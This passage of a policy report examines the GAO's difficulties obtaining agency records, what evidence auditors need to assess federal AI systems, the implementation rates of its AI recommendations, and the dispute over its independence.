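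The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden" and accused the GAO of misunderstanding how agencies manage staff. Repeated requests may well disrupt a small agency, but the outstanding items included proof that the rest of the CFPB's DOGE team had completed security training, which a well-run personnel office should be able to find quickly.

The GAO has preferred negotiation to litigation. It says courts expect the branches to settle disputes over information by accommodation, and that accommodation produced real progress in 2025. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reported that GAO leaders had told staff to consider narrowing their requests but to track missed deadlines, so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in. This approach preserves working relationships, and some auditors will get what they need. But an agency that expects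 no lawsuit has little to lose by waiting. In the DOGE review, two agencies still had not answered basic questions after 18 months.

It is hard to tell how common the problem is. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO officials named OMB, Education, Commerce, SBA, and Housing and Urban Development as particularly uncooperative. Edda Emmanuelli Perez, the GAO's general counsel, told NOTUS that the office was getting what it needed for most of its work, and that it does not count the engagements that run into difficulty. The GAO should start counting them, because Congress cannot otherwise know whether the DOGE review was an exception.

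### What auditors need to see of an AI system

Agencies seem to have cooperated better with audits of AI. SBA officials answered questions about their AI inventory for an audit that senior Democrats had requested, although SBA objected to such requests elsewhere. Democrats also requested the audit of the IRS, which agreed to every recommendation. But the auditors relied mainly on inventories, policies and interviews. To test whether a system works, they would need evidence that agencies can more easily lose or withhold.

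Logs record what a system received, what it produced and what the employee then did. Once an agency has deleted them, the GAO can no longer use its legal right to see them. If an agency kept logs for 90 days, the GAO could complete the 40-day procedure in time, but not if it first spent months negotiating. Auditors should therefore ask an agency on the first day of an audit to preserve its logs.

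Test results are agency records if the agency has a copy. But an agency might argue that tests it ran before deployment were part of its internal deliberations. OMB made a similar argument in March 2025, when it took down a legally required website showing how it released money to agencies. It called the data "predecisional", and the GAO replied that the data recorded binding decisions. In July, a federal court ordered OMB to restore the site, and in August an appeals court made it comply while the case continued. Test results for a system already in use look more like factual records than advice, so the GAO would have a good case for getting them. Blocking a GAO lawsuit over the results would take a certificate from the president or OMB's director, Russell Vought.

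Suppliers' own material, such as training data and internal test results, is harder to get. The GAO can subpoena a company only for records that a law or agreement already entitles the GAO to see. Trade secrecy is not a ground for a White House certificate, but the agency being audited may never have obtained the records. Agencies could avoid much of this trouble by writing contracts that require suppliers to keep logs and test results and show them to the GAO. Without such a clause, auditors may have little to examine beyond the company's marketing material.

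Auditors may also want to run their own cases through an agency's model. Section 716 lets the GAO inspect records and, if necessary, sue for them, but it does not mention using an agency's software. If an agency refused to allow this, Congress might have to persuade it.

The GAO can sometimes rely on public records when an agency refuses to cooperate. For much of 2025, the CFPB would not cooperate with an audit of whether it could still carry out its legal duties, so analysts used court filings, official notices and press releases. This is harder with AI, because few agencies publish comparable information about a model's mistakes.

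Audits of military AI involve a further delay after the auditors finish, because the Defense Department has 30 days to review draft reports for sensitive and classified information. Between May and November 2024, it was late with 88% of its sensitivity reviews and 67% of its security reviews. A wait of a few months could make some findings about a fast-changing AI system out of date.

### How the GAO tracks its recommendations

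The GAO lists each recommendation on the report's web page, with its status and a note on the agency's progress. It marks a recommendation as implemented only after checking evidence. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its AI inventory but did not provide it for review, so the GAO kept that recommendation open. Veterans Affairs provided its inventory, but the GAO found that required information was still missing.

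Each year the GAO calculates the share of past recommendations that agencies have implemented. The rate for fiscal year 2026 was 78%, just short of the 80% target. The GAO has not reached 80% since 2021.

The implementation rate rose from 70% in fiscal year 2024 to 77% in 2025, partly because the GAO began giving agencies five years to act instead of four. Its historical data suggest that the extra year adds about four percentage points, so only about three of the seven points reflect better performance. The change is reasonable, since agencies do keep working on old recommendations, but the GAO didn't raise its target to account for the extra year.

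Rates over longer periods are similar. Since 2011 the GAO has published annual reports on overlapping and wasteful federal programs. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of the actions proposed in these reports and partly addressed another 5%.

### The rate for recommendations on AI

The GAO's page for its December 2023 report on AI inventories and other requirements lists four of the 35 recommendations as implemented. Its progress notes date from 2024, the latest from August. In November 2026, GAO (2026) said that agencies had acted during the fiscal year on recommendations to improve their AI oversight, so the number implemented may now be higher.

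Agencies have done much better on some other AI recommendations.

| Subject | Report | Implemented | Rate | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories and other AI requirements | December 2023 | 4 of 35 | 11% | August 2024 |
| Defense Department's AI workforce | December 2023 | 0 of 3 | 0% | September 2025 |
| AI at the IRS | Three earlier reports | 2 of 16 | 13% | December 2025 |
| Defense Department's AI planning | 2022 | 6 of 7 | 86% | August 2025 |
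| Tracking of facial recognition | June 2021 | 10 of 13 | 77% | November 2023 |
| All five | | 22 of 74 | 30% | |

The combined rate of 30% is rough, because the dates differ and it leaves out other recommendations the GAO has made on AI, but it is still far below 78%.

Much of the gap is probably due to the recommendations' age. The 78% covers recommendations that agencies have had five years to carry out, while the notes on the 35 stop after about eight months. At the usual pace of 70% in four years, agencies would have carried out about 25 of the 35 by December 2027. The 35 should enter the GAO's five-year rate in fiscal year 2029, midway through the new plan. Age does not explain everything, though, since the Defense Department had carried out none of its three workforce recommendations after 21 months.

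The rate also does not count partial progress. OMB had carried out most of the GAO's recommendation on AI guidance by May 2024 but had not given agencies a template for their plans. The Office of Personnel Management had estimated how many federal jobs involved AI but had not updated the job category. Both recommendations remained open.

AI rules also change faster than agencies can follow them. The GAO's page lists none of the 15 recommendations on inventories as implemented. The Transportation Department submitted an inventory in May 2024, but it had followed an earlier year's instructions and would have to update the inventory. An agency that corrects its inventory one year can fall short again the next, so the GAO has to decide which year's rules are fair to apply.

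A change in policy can also undo the action that satisfied a recommendation. The GAO had recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI guidance, and closed the recommendation in July 2024 because President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the necessary actions and deadlines. President Trump rescinded that order six months later, but the GAO still counts the recommendation among the four implemented.

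Two of the other three successes came from a single Office of Personnel Management memorandum on programs that move employees with AI skills between agencies. The third came when the Department of Transportation reviewed its powers over AI and sent its plans to OMB. All four steps were useful, but agencies could complete them mainly by writing documents. Carrying out a recommendation to retest a model or stop using it would require more work and might take longer.

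One of the 35 recommendations may never be implemented. It was for the US Agency for International Development to update its AI inventory, and the Trump administration has since moved to dismantle that agency.

### How the GAO can press for action

The mildest way the GAO presses agencies to act on its recommendations is by sending letters. In 2025 it wrote to the heads of 31 departments and agencies about the recommendations it considered most important. For the first time, it also wrote to some chief information officers and chief financial officers. Writing to chief information officers could help with AI oversight, since they can order an AI inventory completed without the department head's involvement.

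Hearings bring more attention, because agency officials may have to explain in public why they have not acted. But the GAO testifies only when a committee invites it, and invitations have become rarer. Its witnesses testified 72 times in fiscal year 2022, 60 times in 2024 and 47 times in 2026, against a target of 90. About 59% of the 2025 testimonies covered subjects on the High Risk List, which has no entry for AI. The topics the GAO highlighted from that year included quantum computing and software licenses, but not AI.

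For fiscal year 2027, the GAO has replaced its target of 90 testimonies with a target of testifying at 4% of the hearings where it might be asked to do so. This should give a fairer picture when Congress holds fewer such hearings. The new target may also be easier to meet, since 47 testimonies would be enough unless there were more than 1,175 of these hearings. The GAO should publish the number of hearings as well as the percentage, or readers will not know whether its influence has grown.

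In fiscal year 2025, members and witnesses cited the GAO in more than 185 hearings where it did not testify. Lawmakers can use a good GAO report to question an agency head even when no auditor is present.

When an agency will not act, the GAO can ask Congress to consider changing the law, as it did over the Defense Department's unfinished work on AI. Congress rarely acts quickly. It fully addressed 11 of these requests in the year to May 2026, according to the GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). One of them, on controlling the cost of Medicaid experiments, dated from January 2008.

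Lawmakers can also put the GAO's advice into bills that have to pass. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 contained more than 60 directives consistent with the GAO's work, and that year's spending bills had more than 30 provisions that drew on it. Some of these might have passed without the GAO, and its published examples concern subjects such as barracks and drone safety rather than AI. But this is probably the most promising route for AI recommendations, because Congress passes such bills every year and agencies are required to follow them.

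### The dispute over the GAO's independence

The Daily Herald reported that Vought has questioned whether the GAO should exist. Mark Paoletta, as OMB's general counsel, called the GAO's requests for information on withheld foreign aid "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive". After moving to the CFPB, he complained of "arbitrary deadlines" and dismissed the GAO's audit there as the work of "hyper-partisan Democrat members".

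Critics have a point about who chooses the audit subjects. Democrats requested the DOGE and CFPB audits, presumably hoping for findings that would embarrass the administration. Even fair audits can give a one-sided picture if only one party requests them, though Republicans have the same right to make requests.

The GAO's findings are a better test of its fairness than its list of requests, and several do not fit the charge of partisanship. It criticized the Biden administration's Education Department for delaying access to records and exposed errors that led 432,000 fewer people to apply for student aid. It concluded that a Republican senator's 11-month block on military promotions during the Biden administration had not harmed combat readiness. Its review of the labor board found no sign of DOGE access in the period it covered. Agencies' refusals in 2025 also delayed work requested by Republicans,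 who were then in the majority.

Defenders of the GAO also argue on constitutional grounds that Congress, which decides how the government spends money and writes the laws that agencies carry out, cannot do either well if agencies choose what it may know. Liz Hempowicz of the watchdog group American Oversight told NOTUS that a ranking member represents the public just as a chair does. Janice Luong of the Project On Government Oversight wants Congress to speak up for the GAO, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for subpoenas. In *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, Lawrence (2026) described the vacancy at the top of the GAO as a point at which Congress could reassert itself or retreat further.

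The administration can reasonably disagree with the GAO's conclusions and decline its nonbinding advice. It has a much weaker case for withholding records, because Congress gave the GAO a legal right to them, with exceptions for the most sensitive cases. An agency that thinks the auditors are biased would do better to give them the full evidence and publish its objections.

OMB's attitude matters most for AI because OMB writes the rules agencies follow. Gene Dodaro told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that OMB no longer held regular meetings with the GAO. If that continues, auditors will have to judge OMB's next AI guidance, due by April 2027, without hearing from the officials who wrote it.
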